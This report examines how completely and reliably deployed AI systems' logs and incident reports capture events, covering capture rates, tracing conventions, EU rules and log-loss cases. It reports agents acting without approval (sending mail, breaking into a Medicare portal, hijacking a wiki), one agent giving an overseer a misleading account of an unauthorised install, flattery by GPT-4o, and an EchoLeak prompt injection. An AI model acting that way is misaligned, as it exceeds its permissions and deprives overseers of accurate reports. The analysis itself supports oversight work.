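# Completeness and Reliability of Incident and Usage Logs from Deployed AI Systems

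## What AI logs and incident reports are, and how an event reaches a regulator

Companies that run AI systems keep usage logs. Each record in a log stores one event, such as a user's question, the system's answer, a call to an outside tool, or an error. Nearly all of these records describe routine work. Occasionally one describes an incident, an event that caused harm or breached a safety or security rule. Somebody may then write an incident report, an account of the incident for a regulator, a database or the public. Regulators ordinarily see the report but not the log, so how much they know about AI systems in use depends on how many incidents are reported and how accurately and completely the reports describe them.

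Logs and incident reports are handled by the provider, which develops the AI model or system, and the deployer, which puts it to use. One company can be both. An agent, an AI system that carries out tasks with tools such as a browser or a mail account, also needs a harness, the software that runs it, calls the tools and usually writes the log. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) calls this layer scaffolding and treats it as a possible cause of incidents. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) audited sixteen agent frameworks and found that in every one the harness was the only writer of the record.

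Suppose an insurer deploys an agent to handle customer mail. The agent may draft replies, but an employee has to approve each one before it goes out. A car repair shop asks for all the correspondence about a claim, and the agent forwards it without approval, including the customer's bank details and medical notes. Similar failures have occurred in tests. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an agent with access to its owner's mailbox that refused a direct request for a Social Security number, but disclosed it, along with bank and medical details, when asked to forward the full email. NDTV reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had found its model Claude Opus 4.6 sending emails without permission in tests.

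The insurer's email is an incident both because it breached the approval rule and because it exposed private data. If a filter on the mail server had stopped it, it would have been a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. Definitions differ on whether a near miss is an incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) counts near misses as incidents and separates both from the conditions that come before them, such as a flaw in the system that has not yet been exposed to the outside world. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions in use. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, includes near harm, while the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, and the EU's AI Act count only realised harm. The blocked email could therefore appear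 in one collection and be absent from another even if no record was lost. The OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Gains Autonomous Gmail Email Sending, Raising Potential Risks* (2026), an entry with AI-generated text in its monitor of AI news, applies the narrower definition. It classes Claude's new option of sending mail without the user's confirmation as a hazard, because no harm had yet occurred.

### From the sent email to the regulator's desk

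An event is anything an AI system did, or that happened to it, whether or not software recorded it. The forwarded email became an event as soon as it was sent. Six more things have to happen before a regulator learns about it.

First the harness has to record the event, including the time, the call to the mail tool, the recipient and the result. Harnesses do not always do this. Dai and colleagues ran SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming tasks, as released, and on 19 of 28 runs its saved records lacked tool calls the model had made. The harness had rejected those calls, for instance because the model sent several in one reply, and it recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. If a mail agent's harness worked the same way, it would keep no record of a near miss in which it rejected a forbidden email.

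The record then has to travel from the machine where the harness runs to the storage where the deployer (or the provider, if it hosts the agent) keeps its logs. A network fault can lose the record on the way. Once stored, the record has to be kept until someone needs it. Deployers may delete logs to save money or to protect the personal data in them, and Sidhu and colleagues point out that trimming logs for privacy can leave too little detail to trace what happened.

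Recognition is the stage at which a person or a program identifies an incident in the record. In the insurer's log, the forwarded email is one line among thousands, and its result, "sent", makes it look like a success. Only someone who checks it against the approval rule and finds no approval will recognize the incident. Sidhu and colleagues describe providers using classifiers to screen inputs and outputs as they pass, running slower checks on flagged exchanges, and periodically reviewing aggregated logs. They also cite a study of generative-AI cloud services by Yan and colleagues (2025), in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. That study covered production incidents rather than agents breaking rules, so the figure applies only loosely here.

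An agent's own account of an event can also obstruct reporting. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes a deployed agent that tried to install software without authorisation. Eighteen hours later, the agent told a second, oversight agent that the installation had failed because a component and administrator rights were missing. It did not mention that nobody had approved the installation, so someone who had only that message would have seen a technical fault.

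Next, the deployer or provider has to report the event, often with some discretion within whatever legal duty applies. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set up a voluntary procedure in September 2026. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, any employee may flag a case, and investigators then assess what happened and whether it affected anyone outside the company. The company aims to publish a case within six business days if it is ready, and within 12 if it needs a little more work. Complex cases have no fixed date.

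Last, somebody at the regulator has to read what arrives. That is less of a formality than it sounds, as an Australian case from 2026 shows, one with dates for nearly every stage. The agent was an internal OpenAI one and no deployed product, and the first recipient was the agency whose system it had entered, not a regulator, but the path is much the same. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives the sequence:

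- **19 June:** the agent breaks into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.
- **12 August:** by this date OpenAI's security team has documented the event, after a review spanning billions of runs.
- **10 September:** OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public.
- **11 September:** the agency's staff find the message in a daily sweep of the inbox, almost 36 hours after it came in.
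- **15 September:** they confirm the vulnerability, mark the impact as low and inform the Australian Signals Directorate, a digital intelligence agency.
- **19 September:** word reaches the Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute.

Recognizing the intrusion thus took up to 54 days, deciding to report it took at least 29, and the email went unread for a day and a half. The August review would have found nothing from June if OpenAI had kept its records for only 30 days. The agency's own systems had missed the intrusion, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026).

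### Completeness, integrity, accuracy and timeliness

A log is complete if every event that should have a record has one. It has integrity if nobody has changed the records since the harness wrote them. It is accurate if the records describe the events correctly, and timely if they reach the people who need them in time to act on them. A log can have some of these properties without the others, which calling it "reliable" can obscure.

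If the harness crashes just after the agent sends the insurer's email and before it writes the record, the log will be missing the email but can still have perfect integrity. A hash chain, in which each record carries a fingerprint of the one before so that later changes show, would still verify from end to end. If the harness does write a record, but copies the recipient from the agent's own summary, which named the customer instead of the repair shop, the log is complete and unaltered but wrong. A correct record can also lose its integrity later if an employee adds an approval that nobody gave. Even a log with none of these faults does little to help the customer if it sits on one machine for a month while strangers have the bank details.

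The same four properties apply to reports, and the Medicare notice fell short on more than timeliness. In its email of 10 September, OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence of access to credentials. Its later statement, quoted in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. OpenAI also later added a fire-history service in New South Wales to the list of affected services, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government wishing it the 'best'*. These changes do not necessarily mean that anyone hid anything, since investigators often learn the facts piecemeal.

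Timeliness conflicts with completeness because an early report can contain only what investigators know by then. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Sidhu and colleagues propose easing this conflict by splitting the report. The reporter would first send what it can reasonably supply, marking each entry as known, estimated or unknown, and then fill in the rest through follow-up reports under the same number.

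### The capture rate

The capture rate is the share of real events that reach a given stage. An event has to pass each stage to get to the next, so the share that ends in a report is a product:

$$C = P(\text{recorded}) \times P(\text{delivered} \mid \text{recorded}) \times P(\text{kept} \mid \text{delivered}) \times P(\text{recognised} \mid \text{kept}) \times P(\text{reported} \mid \text{recognised})$$

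The vertical bar means "given that". The example below starts with 1,000 events like the insurer's email, all of which should end in a report, and assigns a rate to each stage. These rates are illustrative rather than measured.

| Stage | Who acts | Share that passes | Events left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | Harness | 0.90 | 900 |
| Delivered to storage | Harness, deployer or provider | 0.95 | 855 |
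| Kept | Deployer or provider | 0.80 | 684 |
| Recognised as an incident | Deployer or provider | 0.50 | 342 |
| Reported | Deployer or provider | 0.60 | 205 |

About 205 reports reach the regulator, a capture rate of 20.5%, although no single stage loses more than half of the events that enter it. Recognition, the weakest stage, has the most room for improvement. Raising it from 0.50 to 0.60 would increase the total to 246, while perfect recording would increase it only to 228. If the regulator's staff read nine in ten of the 205 reports, they would know of about 185 events.

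Multiplying the rates for each stage is valid only if each rate counts just the events that reached that stage. Suppose a single outage takes down both the log writer and the network, and 100 of 1,000 events occur during it. The other 900 get through, but because each component works for 90% of events, multiplying 0.9 by 0.9 would give only 810. Rates from routine traffic can instead make the estimate too high. A harness that drops only the replies it cannot handle will lose few records overall, but those may come from the runs in which the agent behaved oddly.

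The product also counts only events that reach the regulator through the log. The regulator might instead learn of an event from a complaint by the insurer's customer or from a journalist. If outsiders reported about one in ten of the 795 events that the log path lost, the total would rise from 205 to about 285. Extra routes help in aviation, although a bird strike is easier to notice than a misdirected email. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reach the US Federal Aviation Administration's reporting systems. Most of those reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute.

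### Accident, design and suppression

Accidental loss is loss that nobody chose, such as when the harness crashes, a disk fills up, or the network fails. Loss by design results from a choice someone made for another reason, such as deleting records after 30 days, storing only a sample, or setting a threshold below which nobody writes a report. In deliberate suppression, someone prevents or removes a record or report so that others will not find out what happened. The insurer's email could be lost in a power cut, removed under a deletion schedule, or deleted by a manager who feared a fine, and the log might look the same in all three cases.

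How well anyone can estimate what is missing depends heavily on why it is missing. Accidental losses are mostly unrelated to the type of event, so the surviving records may be a fair sample, except that these losses cluster in outages and busy hours. Records left out by design are left out according to a rule, and someone who knows the rule can work out what sort of event is missing. People who suppress reports pick the events they most want to hide, which are likely to be the serious ones.

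Outsiders may struggle to tell loss by design from suppression, because the two can differ only in motive. In spring 2026 OpenAI's agents hijacked a dormant German wiki site. Company officials knew and chose not to disclose it, according to Reuters reporting in The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. OpenAI said the activity did not amount to a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. If one takes the company at its word, this was loss by design, because it had no criteria for disclosing unauthorised activity short of a breach. It said it would develop some. A sceptic can answer that OpenAI itself decided whether the activity counted as an incident, and that it acknowledged some other incidents only after third parties made them public.

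## What deployed AI systems record and leave unrecorded

When the insurer's customer complains, an investigator will want to know why the agent forwarded the file. She can find out from the logs only if somebody decided beforehand to record the relevant information. To work out what should be recorded, Ezell and colleagues listed the possible causes of an agent incident and then the information that would help an investigator confirm or rule out each one.

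### What an investigator needs

Ezell and colleagues sort causes into three groups. System factors are choices in the agent's development, such as its training data, its standing instructions (the system prompt) or the design of the harness. Contextual factors, such as an ambiguous task, a tool with too much access or a web page containing malicious instructions, belong to the particular use. Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent handled the task, such as overlooking or misunderstanding an input. The label doesn't imply that agents think as people do. One incident can have all three kinds of cause. The insurer's harness may have failed to enforce the approval rule, the repair shop may have asked too broadly for "all correspondence", and the model may have overlooked the medical notes.

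| Information | Examples | Causal question |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Prompts, web pages and messages the agent received, reasoning traces, outputs, timestamps | What was in front of the agent, and where did its handling of the task go wrong? |
| System documentation and configuration | Model version, change logs, harness code, settings | Did the design, or a recent change to it, make the failure likely? |
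| Tool information | Tool version, permissions, errors, state before and after use | Did a tool fail, mislead the agent or give it more access than it needed? |

Some entries in an activity log help identify only one kind of cause. User prompts help with causes in the context, and logs of harness components help with causes in the system. Reasoning traces, the text a model generates while working towards an answer, can help with all three kinds, but Ezell and colleagues note that this text does not always match the reasoning behind the final action. If the agent wrote that the repair shop was entitled to the whole file, the investigator has a lead but still needs other evidence.

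In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. Activity logs would have shown the flattery in users' conversations, but not its cause. To find the cause, OpenAI had to examine its own changes, and it concluded that several of them, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, may have combined badly. An outside investigator would need the change log to reach the same conclusion.

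Tools raise a different problem because part of their state may never pass through the agent. A browser agent's log may consist of screenshots, which may not show whether the user or the agent accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session. Sidhu and colleagues add organisational records to the list, such as documented safeguards and approval pathways. These records matter a great deal to the insurer because the breach consists partly of a missing approval, and approvals may be stored in an office workflow system that the harness never accesses.

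Ezell and colleagues tried their framework on EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office documents and email. A malicious email could make Copilot reveal confidential data. They could name likely causes in each group from public information, but they could not tell whether the model had mistaken the hidden commands for a user's request or had identified them as malicious and complied anyway. To find out, they would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and the reasoning traces.

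### What the logs usually contain

A single agent run can leave records with the provider, with the deployer and in the tools the agent uses. The provider can store the prompts that the harness sends to the model through the provider's API, and the outputs that the model returns. Users who report a problem to OpenAI can include a conversation ID, which the company uses to find the matching log. But the provider sees only what passes through the model. Its records would contain the agent's request to send the email, but would contain the outcome only if the harness returned the mail tool's result to the model.

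The deployer's own record is often a trace, which ties together the steps of one run. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that maintains common formats for software's operating data, has drawn up conventions for tracing generative AI. Each step becomes a "span", a record of one operation with a set of named fields. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* assigns every field a requirement level. Applied to the insurer's email, some of the main ones look like this:

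| Field | Requirement level | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Required | Execute a tool |
| Error type | Required if the operation failed | Absent, because the email went out |
| Tool name | Recommended | The mail tool |
| Exact model that responded | Recommended, on the span for the model call | Name and version |
| System instructions | Opt-in | The approval rule, if the prompt contained it |
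| Input messages | Opt-in | The repair shop's request |
| Tool arguments | Opt-in | Recipient and attachments |
| Tool result | Opt-in | "Sent" |

The conventions advise that instrumentation, the code that generates the trace, should not capture system instructions, user messages or model outputs unless the user opts in. They cite sensitivity, size, storage cost and regulation. With these defaults, the insurer would have a record that the agent ran its mail tool at a certain time without an error, but not of the recipient. A default trace preserves a good part of the configuration that Ezell and colleagues ask for, but very little of the activity log.

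Deployers who want the content can write it into the trace, or keep it in separate storage and put a reference in the trace. OpenTelemetry recommends separate storage for production systems with sensitive or bulky data because this allows stricter access controls. It does not yet define a common method for recording the references, and its text has a "to do" note in that place.

Opting in doesn't guarantee coverage either. Applications often run tools directly, and OpenTelemetry encourages developers to add tracing code by hand for any tool call that the automatic instrumentation misses. If they forget, the call leaves no span. The instrumentation also infers the provider's name, which can be wrong when requests pass through an intermediary.

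The conventions are also unfinished. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved them to their own repository in June 2026, where they still had "Development" status, and that no official release existed as of 21 August. Two products that both claim to follow OpenTelemetry may therefore record different fields. The levels in the table date from before the June move.

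Large office suites offer ready-made audit records. For Microsoft 365 Copilot, Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes three sources: audit records that list the files Copilot used, compliance records of each interaction in the user's mailbox, and a programming interface that returns the interaction history. In August 2025, the preview field in the compliance records was blank for some responses, apparently because Microsoft had changed the format. The text of those responses was still in an encoded block elsewhere in the record, but a script that read only the preview would have missed it.

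Audit logs can also start recording some actions late. Microsoft (2025) announced that between late October and mid-November 2025 it would begin logging administrators' actions on Copilot agents by default, including deployments, updates and changes to settings. An investigator would use these entries to check whether somebody had altered an agent shortly before an incident.

### Deletion, redaction and tools without logs

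Some records are deleted because a contract or a retention schedule requires it. Ezell and colleagues report that under Anthropic's terms in 2025, the company kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies, and otherwise as the law required. The longer period helps only if a person or an automated system flags the exchange within the first 30 days. The insurer's agent was answering an ordinary business request, which a filter for policy violations could easily miss.

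A simple model shows how much the deletion period matters. Suppose the delay between an event and its discovery follows an exponential distribution with a mean of $m$ days, so that most discoveries come fairly soon and a few come very late. If the company deletes records after $R$ days, the share of incidents whose records still exist on discovery is

$$P(\text{kept until discovery}) = 1 - e^{-R/m}$$

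If incidents take an average of 60 days to be recognized, deleting logs after 30 days leaves records for about 39% of them, and deleting logs after six months leaves records for about 95%. The 60-day average is an assumption, but it is not far-fetched, since OpenAI took up to 54 days to recognize the Medicare intrusion.

Under a zero-data-retention agreement, the provider stores no inputs or outputs by default. OpenAI and Anthropic both offered such agreements to approved customers in 2025. If the insurer had one and ran its traces with OpenTelemetry's defaults, neither the insurer nor the provider would have the text of the repair shop's request or the agent's reply, and each might assume that the other did. Ezell and colleagues accept that a fuller investigation may be impossible in such cases, but suggest that strict eligibility rules could at least reduce misuse. That seems right, but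 vetting customers does much less to prevent accidents, because a reputable insurer's agent can misdirect an email as easily as anyone else's.

Redaction keeps the record but removes part of its content. If software strips bank details and medical terms from an email before storing it, an investigator can see that the email went to the wrong address but may be unable to tell whose data it contained or whom to notify. Truncating long messages, which OpenTelemetry's conventions allow, can also remove evidence. In a case like EchoLeak, the missing text might include the malicious instructions.

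The remaining gap is in what tools do after an agent calls them. Ezell and colleagues mention an agent that had remote access to a user's computer, made unintended system changes and left the computer unusable. In a setup like that, the harness may record the agent's command while the program that carries it out keeps no log of the effects. If an agent runs a script that sends ten emails, and neither the script nor the mail server records them, the usage log will show only one successful tool call. Harnesses can also omit calls the model made, as the audit of SWE-agent found.

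### The privacy case for recording less

Full logs endanger the people whose data they contain. To record the insurer's incident completely, the harness would have to copy the customer's bank details and medical notes into the log, alongside those of every other customer whose mail the agent handled. Anyone who broke into the log could take far more data than the repair shop received. Replacing names with codes reduces the risk but does not remove it, and Sidhu and colleagues cite research on attacks that undo such protection.

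Detailed logs can also create legal risk. Office 365 for IT Pros relays a warning from the law firm Redgrave about discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when one side can demand documents from the other. Copilot may briefly open many files while looking for an answer, and if the log lists them all, an opponent can argue that all of them might be relevant. Keeping fewer records leaves a company with less to search and hand over, which is a legitimate reason to log less but can also serve as an excuse for a company with something to hide.

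Ezell and colleagues propose that developers keep complete logs for a default period and extend it if an investigation needs more time. Developers would also keep logs longer where incidents are more likely or more serious, for example when an agent helps with financial decisions, can make purchases from a user's account, or views weapon-related content. Incident reports would include only redacted extracts from the logs, and investigators could request the rest.

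These proposals answer the objection in part. Separate storage and short default periods limit who can read the data and for how long, but the sensitive copy still exists. The recipient, the time and an approval number (or its absence) would be enough for the investigator to establish that the agent broke the approval rule, and the insurer could keep those fields for years at little risk. She would need the messages to establish why the agent broke it. A deployer could therefore keep the basic fields for a long period and the messages for a short one. If an incident surfaced after a year, however, the investigator could prove what happened but perhaps not explain it.

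### The EU's minimum

The EU's AI Act takes some of these decisions away from companies, although only for high-risk systems. As adopted in 2024, it contains three logging duties:

- **Article 12** requires that a high-risk system can automatically record events throughout its lifetime. The events must be relevant to spotting risks or substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring of the product after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring of its operation.
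- **Article 19** requires providers to keep the automatically generated logs that are under their control.
- **Article 26(6)** places the same duty on deployers for the logs under theirs.

Providers and deployers must keep the logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. The six-month minimum would rule out relying on a provider's 30-day API records as the only log of a high-risk system.

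Article 12 is much vaguer about what logs must contain. It lists minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database: the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. For other systems, it gives only the purposes the logs must serve. It is therefore debatable whether a trace with no prompts or outputs would comply. A deployer could argue that tool names and errors are enough to spot a risk, and a regulator could answer that they plainly would not have been enough in the insurer's case.

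None of this applies yet, because the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for those under the product laws in Annex I. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes Annex III systems as stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services, and Annex I systems as AI embedded in regulated products. The duties would otherwise have applied to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026. Under a grace period in Article 111(2), most systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes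 significantly.

The logging duties in these articles probably wouldn't apply to the insurer's agent in any case. Annex III covers AI that assesses risk or sets prices for life and health insurance, and an agent that answers mail about car claims does neither. It could handle the same medical notes as a high-risk system without being required by these articles to keep logs.

### ISO/IEC 24970

Companies that want more detail on what Article 12 requires will probably turn to technical standards. The closest is ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging. Its draft went out for a vote in November 2025, and Europe's standards bodies circulated the same text under the title *Artificial intelligence* (CEN-CENELEC, 2025).

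The draft makes risk the main test for what to log. An organisation has to consider it when deciding which events to detect, which of those are relevant, and which relevant ones to record. Events that could trigger logging include software errors, unusual inputs, suspected attacks, user requests, signs that the model's performance is drifting, and human interventions. Entries should follow the order of events where technically feasible. A separate clause distinguishes information that an entry must contain from information that it should contain.

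Much of the draft's practical value may lie in the documentation it requires. The organisation must explain and justify its criteria for logging events and its privacy and storage limits. It must also state its retention policy and specify what happens when logging fails, for example when the log's memory is full. These documents would help an outsider distinguish records that are missing by design from records that were suppressed. One weakness of the approach is that two companies with similar agents can assess the risks differently and end up with logs that nobody can compare. According to the draft's introduction, developers and stakeholders also cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running, so any initial list of events is provisional.

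*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final-draft stage by June 2026. It stresses that neither this standard nor its European companion, prEN 18229-1, which is meant to connect the technical work to the Act, was final. The project page for the German edition, DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, already refers to "ISO/IEC 24970:2026", but a year in a project title doesn't establish that ISO has published the text. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* lists the companion as unpublished, with a planned date of 30 May 2027, and the European edition of ISO/IEC 24970 has a planned date of 14 June 2027. If both dates hold, companies with Annex III systems will have the standards about six months before their duties begin.

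### The Copilot audit-log gap

A customer can choose the right settings and still get an incomplete log, as users of Microsoft 365 Copilot learned in August 2025. When Copilot uses a file to answer a request, the customer's audit log should name the file, but for some requests it did not. Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio noticed this on 4 July while testing a product that relied on the log, and told Microsoft. In Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You*, he described the result as an empty audit log.

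Other accounts differ slightly. Office 365 for IT Pros wrote that the audit event existed but lacked the file's name, and heise online's *AI assistant* referred to an empty log entry. If these accounts are right, the gap was harder to notice than a missing record, because the number of log entries would still have matched the number of Copilot interactions. Someone who searched the log for a confidential file to see who had obtained its contents would have found nothing.

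Microsoft rated the flaw "important", one level below "critical", and completed its fix on 17 August. It told Korman on 14 August that it did not plan to inform customers. It also did not assign a CVE number, the public identifier that security teams use to track vulnerabilities. It first explained that customers did not need to act, and later that the flaw was not critical. Customers learned of the gap from Korman's article of 19 August and the press coverage that followed.

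Microsoft's first reason holds for the software, which it updated automatically, but not for the old logs. A hospital or bank that had relied on those logs to show who had seen a file needed to know that they might be wrong, and it couldn't learn that from an update. Korman found the flaw by accident, so ordinary use could have produced gaps without anyone intending to hide something. The problem was also at least a year old, since Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity had described it at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024, according to heise online. A customer that deleted its audit logs after six months would no longer have had those from the first six months after his talk.

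Public incident collections did record the case. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218* covers the flaw and Microsoft's reported decision not to notify customers. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025) classes it as an incident, but its explanation describes a security risk that could cause harm, which sounds more like a hazard under the OECD's own definition.

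Office 365 for IT Pros tested the fix with a single request in August 2025, and the new audit record listed the files as it should. The fix could not recover information missing from earlier entries, so an administrator who finds an old Copilot entry with no file name may be unable to tell whether Copilot used no file or the log omitted it.

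## Event-driven and polled reporting during outages

A harness usually writes its records on the machine where it runs, but investigators usually look for them elsewhere, so the records have to be transferred. In event-driven reporting (push), the source sends a record whenever an event occurs. In polled reporting (pull), the receiver requests records, or the system's current state, at intervals. The same choice arises at later stages, including the last. When OpenAI emailed Services Australia about the Medicare intrusion, it pushed a message into an inbox that the agency's staff polled once a day.

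### Sending a record and confirming that it arrived

Suppose the insurer's harness pushes its records to a central log server. A careful version works like this:

1. The harness gives the record a unique identifier and writes it to its own disk.
2. It sends a copy to the server.
3. The server saves the copy to its disk and then returns an acknowledgement, a short message confirming receipt.
4. The harness deletes its own copy once the acknowledgement arrives. If none arrives within, say, 30 seconds, it sends the record again, and it waits longer after each failed attempt.

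If the server acknowledges a record but crashes before saving it, the record is lost, because the harness deletes its own copy once it receives the acknowledgement. A restart also erases any unsent records that the harness keeps in memory rather than on disk.

A simpler harness would send each record once, without retrying. Engineers call this at-most-once delivery, because each record arrives either once or not at all. Retrying until the server acknowledges the record gives at-least-once delivery. No record is lost as long as the harness keeps its copy and continues retrying, but some records arrive twice. This happens when the server saves a record and the network then drops the acknowledgement. The harness receives no acknowledgement, just as if the record had been lost, so it sends the record again.

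Without a way to remove duplicates, the insurer's log might show two emails to the repair shop when the agent sent only one. The unique identifier solves this because the server can discard any record whose identifier it already has. The harness has to assign the identifier once, when it first writes the record, because a new identifier at each attempt would make every retry look like a new event. Comparing the text of the records instead could lead the server to discard a real event, since an agent can send the same email twice.

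*REGAL* (Agrawal, 2026) describes a design for supplying AI agents with a company's operating data. The design builds each record's identifier from attributes such as source, timestamp, platform and metric name, so that a retry updates the existing entry instead of adding another. This suits measurements taken at known times but would be less safe for a log of individual events, because two tool calls with the same timestamp could get the same identifier, and one would overwrite the other. Adding a counter to the identifier would prevent this.

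### Polling a state and polling a log

A poller can request either a system's current state or the entries in a stored log, and it makes a large difference which.

Suppose a monitoring program checks every 15 minutes whether the insurer's approval rule is switched on. The answer describes only that moment. If an administrator switches the rule off for five minutes, the program notices only if one of its checks happens to fall within those five minutes. Let $T$ be the time between polls and $d$ the duration of the lapse. If the lapse starts at a random point in the polling cycle, a poll falls within it with probability $d/T$, so

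$$P(\text{missed}) = 1 - \frac{d}{T} \qquad \text{for } d < T$$

A program that polls every 15 minutes misses a five-minute lapse two times in three. If three such lapses occur at unrelated times, it has about a 30% chance of missing all of them. Polling every five minutes would catch every one but take three times as many requests.

The formula assumes a random starting point. If a maintenance job switches the rule off every night from 2:01 to 2:06, and the polls run at 2:00 and 2:15, they will never detect the lapse. Someone who knows the polling schedule can also exploit it. Randomising the polling times breaks such patterns, although the polls can still miss a short lapse on any given night.

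A state poller collects no data during an outage, so if the rule switches off and on again before polling resumes, that change never reaches the receiver. But the first successful poll afterwards returns the correct current state and leaves no backlog to process.

A stored log keeps past events readable, so a poller can catch up. The poller tracks how far it has read with a marker called a cursor. In each round it requests the records after the cursor, stores them, and then moves the cursor forward. Anthropic's *Query the Activity Feed*, a guide to the company's audit records for business customers, advises saving the cursor only after storing every page of records it covers. If the poller saved the cursor first and then crashed, it would skip the unstored records when it restarted. With the recommended order, a crash makes the poller read some records twice, which is again at-least-once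 delivery and requires removing duplicates.

### A six-hour outage, worked through

Suppose the connection between the insurer's harness and its log server fails for six hours while the agents keep working. They produce 200 events a minute, or 72,000 in all. The harness has a buffer, a temporary store for unsent records, with room for 50,000. It fills up after 4 hours and 10 minutes, and the insurer loses 22,000 records. For $r$ events a minute, an outage of $D$ minutes and a buffer of $B$ records, the loss is

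$$L = \max(0,\; rD - B)$$

The 22,000 missing records cover 110 minutes. A buffer that overwrites its oldest entries when full loses the first 110 minutes of the outage, while one that drops new entries loses the last 110. An investigator would often rather have the start, particularly if whatever broke the connection also affected the agents.

A larger buffer does not help if the sender discards records too soon. Suppose the harness has room for 100,000 records but discards any record it has not delivered within four hours. When the connection returns after six hours, the records from the first two hours have expired. The insurer loses 24,000 records, slightly more than with the smaller buffer, even though the larger one was never half full.

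| Design | Records received in the end | Records lost |
|---|---|---|
| Event-driven, sends once and keeps no copy | 0 | 72,000 |
| Event-driven, buffer of 50,000, retries until acknowledged | 50,000 | 22,000 |
| Event-driven, buffer of 100,000, gives up on a record after four hours | 48,000 | 24,000 |
| Event-driven, buffer of 100,000, retries until acknowledged | 72,000 | 0 |
| Polled log, source keeps only the latest 50,000 records | 50,000 | 22,000 |
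| Polled log, source keeps records for 30 days | 72,000 | 0 |

Either method can lose 22,000 records or none in the same outage, depending on how much the source can store, whether that storage survives a restart, and how long the source keeps unreceived records. For outages of this kind, durable storage and acknowledgement therefore matter more than the choice between pushing and polling. Acknowledgement matters less in polling because the receiver's cursor does much the same job. But a source that deletes records on a schedule will delete them even if the poller hasn't read them, whereas a source that waits for an acknowledgement will not.

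Buffers of this kind are routine in commercial monitoring. When network faults affected Microsoft's Azure cloud in August 2025, Datadog told customers in *Periodic network interruption communicating with multiple Azure regions* (2025) that some data might arrive late. It expected no noticeable impact because its software buffered data on customers' machines.

The choice of method still affects how soon a report of an event reaches the receiver. Pandey, Saggese and colleagues (2025), in *Medium Access for Push-Pull Data Transmission in 6G Wireless Systems*, point out that a base station that only polls its sensors will detect an anomaly very late, while a sensor that can transmit at will can report it at once. But these unscheduled transmissions interfere with one another. In one of the paper's simulations, reserving more of the channel for polling made the base station more likely to receive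 everything it had requested, but made the sensors' own reports less likely to get through. Pandey and colleagues therefore recommend combining the two methods.

The reasoning applies to AI systems better than the numbers do, because AI companies with ordinary internet connections don't compete for slots on a shared radio channel. Neither the simulation nor the arithmetic above measures how the two methods perform between real AI companies and a regulator. Still, it seems sensible for companies to push urgent incidents and for the regulator to poll the stored log afterwards for anything the push missed. Agrawal combines the methods in a similar way, using the same stored data for alerts and later queries so that they cannot contradict each other.

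### Microsoft's missing security logs

In September 2024, Microsoft lost several weeks of some customers' security logs in much the way the buffer example describes. The fault was in a monitoring agent, a background program (not an AI system) that collects log data. Microsoft had changed its log collection service to fix a different problem. According to the company's preliminary review, quoted in Digitpatrox's *Microsoft warns it lost some customer’s security logs for a month*, the change could make the agent freeze partway through an upload if the service rapidly redirected it to new upload addresses.

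Only the uploading part of the agent froze. The agent kept collecting data and saving it to a cache on the local disk, and after a restart it uploaded whatever the cache held. But on some machines the cache filled up before anyone restarted the agent, and the agent overwrote the oldest data, which Microsoft could not recover.

The fault began at about 23:00 UTC on 2 September, and Microsoft detected it on 5 September. Help Net Security's *Microsoft lost some customers’ cloud security logs* reports that engineers took another two weeks to introduce a workaround. They periodically restarted the agents or servers, which was only partly effective. In the buffer example, restarts would have to be less than 250 minutes apart to prevent all loss.

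Mitiga's *How Missing Logs Impact Cloud Security* (2024), a security vendor's account, lists the gaps by service:

| Service | What it does | Dates of incomplete logs |
|---|---|---|
| Entra | Sign-ins and user accounts | 5 September to 3 October |
| Sentinel | Security alerts | 5 September to 3 October |
| Azure Monitor | Diagnostic logs | 5 September to 3 October |
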